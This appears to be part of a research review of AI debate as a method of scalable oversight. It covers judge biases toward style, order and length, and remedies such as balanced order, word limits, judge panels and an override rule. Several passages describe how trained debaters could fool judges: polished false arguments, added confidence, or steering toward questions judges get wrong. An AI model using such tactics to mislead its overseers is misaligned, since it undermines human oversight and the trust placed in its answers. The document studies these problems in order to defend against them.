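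AI judges can have a problem similar to the halo effect. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion shifts with the other criteria it scores at the same time, even when the answer being judged is unchanged. A developer can avoid this by asking about one criterion per prompt, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main runs, but ten criteria then require ten calls instead of one. Separate criteria don't remove every bias. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes judges that favored answers from their own model family even on fully objective criteria. It also reports that adding irrelevant criteria makes verdicts on code worse.

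### Removing differences in style

Public chatbot rankings such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models, can adjust for style statistically. They add a term to the Bradley-Terry formula that developers use to fit reward models:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(r_A - r_B) + \gamma (x_A - x_B)]}}$$

Here $x$ measures a feature of style, such as length or the number of headings and bulleted lists, and $\gamma$ is the estimated bonus that voters give it. The ranking then uses only the scores $r$. Suppose model A's answers are one standard deviation longer than model B's, the bonus for that much length is 0.4, and A wins 65% of the time. Without the bonus, A would win 55% of the time. A developer could similarly train a debater on the adjusted scores.

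Adjusting for a presentation feature such as length goes wrong when the feature partly reflects substance. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, found that trained raters gave longer essays higher scores even after allowing for the students' command of English. That may be a bias, but developing an argument takes words, so adjusting for length could penalize writers for giving more reasons. Adjustment also covers only the features someone has thought to measure, so a debater that gains nothing from length may learn to sound more confident instead.

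Developers could go further and have another system rewrite both sides' arguments in one plain style before the judge reads them. In the detective-story debates, adding jargon to the same arguments moved verdicts by an estimated seven points, though the true effect could be zero. A plain rewrite should undo any such effect, but it could also change the substance. If an honest debater says a method probably works and the rewriter drops the "probably", a true statement may become false. The rewriter might also strengthen a bad argument by filling in a missing step.

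In Feld and colleagues' experiment, authors checked that editors had kept their meaning. Debaters could do the same, but a debater trained to win would have reason to object to any change that made its arguments less persuasive. To test whether rewriting helps, researchers could run debates on questions with known answers and compare judges' accuracy with the original and the rewritten text.

### Limiting length and balancing order

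Equal word limits stop a debater from winning by volume. The best evidence for them comes from DeepMind's training runs, where the critic had no length limit, its critiques kept growing, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a guide to evaluating language models, suggests cutting the longer of two responses to 120% of the shorter one's length. This rule would work poorly in debates because a debater could cut off a thorough opponent by writing very little. A limit announced in advance avoids that problem, but it still favors a short falsehood over a truth that takes longer to explain.

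To counter the effect of speaking order, the guide recommends running each comparison twice, with the order swapped the second time. If the two verdicts differ, the developer records a tie or asks a person to decide. Suppose a judge picks the true side 84% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, and the errors in the two readings are independent. The two verdicts will then agree in half of the debates, and the agreed verdicts will be right 84% of the time. The developer needs twice as many verdicts and still has to settle the other half of the debates some other way.

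A debater who reads the opponent's argument before writing has an advantage, and swapping the order in which the judge reads the arguments doesn't remove it. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by having both debaters write at the same time. Order can matter within a scoring form too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six AI judges and found that they favored scores at particular positions in the list of options, and that the order of the criteria also affected their verdicts. Rotating the options so that each score appears equally often in each position corrects for the first bias, but it takes several verdicts per answer.

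### Making the judge check specific claims

Software can do some of the checking, such as confirming that a quotation is genuine or running a program on the input that supposedly breaks it. When the judge has to do the checking, results vary. Debate helped AI judges that worked through the critic's claims more than it helped those that treated the claims as testimony, although that comparison covers only five pairings of models.

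People also need to know what to check. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, people were right 73% of the time with GPT-4's research questions and 74% without them. Experts later reviewed the questions for the 12 problems GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of those questions were likely to lead a nonexpert towards the right answer.

Some participants said they became more confident because they had found nothing to contradict the model. This is good reasoning only if their search would probably have turned up a contradiction had the answer been wrong. The research helped somewhat, since people moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. A debate opponent might direct people to the mistake better than a list of questions does. But human checking is slow. At about 20 minutes each, the experiment's 48 questions took one person 16 hours.

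### Using several judges

If five judges are each right 60% of the time and make independent errors, their majority verdict is right 68% of the time:

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.68$$

If the same prose sways all five at once, they always vote together and the majority stays at 60%.

A majority vote can make style effects worse. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time in ordinary debates but only 40% of the time when the false side is much better written. If the judges' errors are independent within each kind of debate, a panel of five will be right 94% of the time in the ordinary debates and 32% in the others. With equal numbers of each, the panel raises average accuracy from 60% to 63%. But a model that learns to write false arguments this well will beat the panel 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single judge.

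*Autorubric* (2026) found that using several copies of one AI judge made only a small difference, which varied by model, while the cost rose in proportion to the number of judges. Mixing different kinds of judges may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* describes its two kinds as "wrong in the same places". Giving more weight to confident judges produced the best result in Carro and colleagues' study, but this depends on confident judges being right more often, and the most confident human judges of the detective stories were right less than half the time. UK AISI lists both pooling judges and weighting them by confidence as open questions for AI training.

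### Training judges and measuring their errors

Experience doesn't reliably protect judges from style. *Where Student Teachers Struggle* describes novice markers as more prone to halo effects from grammar and handwriting, but Fleckenstein and colleagues cite two studies in which experienced markers' scores correlated slightly more strongly with essay length than novices' did. Feedback on specific mistakes is more promising, since Unkelbach's participants learned to distrust easy-to-read statements when earlier ones had been false. To give such feedback, developers need questions with known answers, and those are usually easier than the questions debate is meant for.

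Signal detection theory can show whether training should improve a judge's ability to tell true claims from false ones ($d'$) or correct the judge's leniency ($c$). In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment, people accepted a lone consultant's answer 84% of the time when it was true and 63% of the time when it was false. These rates give a low $d'$ of 0.66 and a $c$ of −0.66, which is a strong leaning towards accepting. If training removed only that leaning, people would accept 63% of true answers and 37% of false ones. Accuracy would rise only from about 60% to 63%, because their main problem was telling true answers from false ones.

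Researchers could measure the effect of style in the same way by showing judges true and false claims in plain or polished prose. Suppose judges accept 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones in plain prose, and 90% and 57% in polished prose. Then $d'$ is about 1.1 in both cases, while $c$ falls from −0.29 to −0.73. Polish has made the judges more willing to accept claims but no worse at telling true from false, so a stricter standard for polished claims could correct the error. If polish lowered $d'$ instead, a stricter standard would reject more true claims along with the false ones, and the judges would need help checking the claims.

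The same approach can test whether judges' confidence is useful. If judges rate their confidence in each verdict, researchers can calculate meta-$d'$, which measures how well those ratings separate right verdicts from wrong ones, in the same units as $d'$. A judge whose meta-$d'$ is far below their $d'$ can tell true claims from false ones but is poor at recognizing which of their own verdicts are right, so giving more weight to their confident votes would add little.

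Other statistical models estimate markers' errors for each criterion. *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability* found that the average error in a large assessment was about 70% of the spread of scores for style and 50% for content. Leaving style out of the total would therefore remove the noisiest scores as well as an irrelevant criterion. These measurements can go out of date, though, because an AI model in training may find tricks that weren't in the test.

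### Letting the opponent override the judge

Geoffrey Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that some of the judge's errors will remain and tries to make debates safe despite them. It considers debates that break a large question into many small ones, of which the judge answers only a few. The judge is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the small questions, but nobody knows which ones.

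Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob may choose a rule $R$ that marks certain questions, and whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he replaces the judge's answer with his own. The marked questions must be rare:

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}[R(x) = 1] \leq \varepsilon$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution from which the questions come.

Suppose Alice's statement is false, but she could win because the judge makes mistakes. Bob can mark exactly the questions that the judge gets wrong and supply the right answers. The judge then in effect makes no errors, and Alice loses. But Bob can also replace correct answers with wrong ones, which makes true statements harder to defend. If there are 10,000 equally likely questions and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, he can override 100 of them. An argument that depends on a single answer will fail, but one that needs only a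 majority of 300 answers will survive if the judge would have given Alice all 300. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that withstands this many errors. Irving isn't sure what happens with debaters of limited ability.

A complete list of marked questions would be too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and asking Cliff whether to override each question as it comes up. Cliff returns to his saved state after every question, so he can't change his policy halfway through. The developer can also test him on sample questions to check that he doesn't override too many. But Cliff has to work out much of his strategy before the debate begins.

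The meaning of "a small fraction" depends on the distribution. If $\mu$ covers the questions people normally face, assuming that they make few mistakes may be reasonable. But trained debaters could steer the debate towards strange questions that make up less than 1% of normal ones and that people nearly always get wrong. If $\mu$ covers the questions that trained debaters raise, developers can observe the distribution, but they have less reason to assume that people answer those questions well. Irving acknowledges that the limit on errors is an assumption in either case. Style adds to the problem because a debater may be able to reword a question that the judge would get right so that the judge gets it wrong.

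In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could set $\varepsilon$ by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with the judge's. Dai also worried that Bob might have too much power. Suppose the debate is about whether a particular computer program ever stops running, and the judge can answer that question for any program. The answers relevant to this program are a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so Bob could override all of them and Alice would lose even if she was right.

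Irving replied that developers could sometimes estimate $\varepsilon$ by paying for better answers, for example from teams of experts with more time, provided they know $\mu$. Otherwise, they could raise $\varepsilon$ until the debates stop producing useful work and then lower it a little. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing", since it bases $\varepsilon$ on how much protection developers can add while keeping the debates useful, and not on how often the judge is wrong. He didn't address the example of the computer program.

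### Searching for the point in dispute together

In a debate, a side that admits it is wrong loses. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem with disagreement resolution, in which two models that have given different answers try to find the right one together. At each turn, both models read the previous arguments and identify the crux, the specific premise or step they disagree on. Each then updates its confidence, keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model reads the exchange and gives a verdict.

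The test used two pairs of models, two weak judges, and 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one model in the pair had answered correctly. The table gives the average accuracy for each pair.

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Both models advise separately | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
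| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better model's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, and eight of those differences were statistically significant. But taking the first answer of the better model in each pair would have been slightly more accurate overall than disagreement resolution. The models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, which left the judge little to do, and the one judge whose acceptance rate was reported adopted their shared answer at least 99.5% of the time. Accepting whatever the models agree on keeps a judge from being swayed by the better-written side, but it also means the judge won't catch a mistake the models share.

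Disagreement resolution depends on the models being honest, which Jiang and colleagues assume. It also depends on the models detecting their own errors, but they were often confident when they kept or adopted a wrong answer. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution. The experiment didn't train the models, and training that rewarded agreement might teach them to agree on whatever the judge would accept. A safer use might be to let the models narrow the dispute together and then have the judge check the main point they still disagree on.

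### Which remedies have the best evidence

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they keep verdicts based on the substance, not by how much they might eventually achieve. Balanced order ranks first because it works by design, although it corrects only one bias.

| Remedy | Why it ranks here | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Balanced order | Averaging over both orders cancels a fixed preference for one position | At least twice as many verdicts |
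| 2. Separate criteria | Extensive interview research, but rubrics failed to protect essay markers | More calls, and criteria that fit the task |
| 3. Word limits | Direct evidence from training, in one set of mathematics experiments | Less room for subtle explanations |
| 4. Checking claims | Goes with better AI verdicts, but guided research didn't help people | Judges' time |
| 5. Disagreement resolution | One experiment, with AI judges and models assumed to be honest | No protection from shared errors |
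| 6. Feedback and error models | Support from psychology, but not from debates | Questions with known answers |
| 7. Equalizing style | Adjustment works only for measured features, and the case for rewriting is indirect | Possible loss of substance |
| 8. Several judges | Reduces random error but can amplify a shared bias | Cost grows with each judge |
| 9. Override rule | A theoretical argument that rests on an untested assumption | Some true claims lose |
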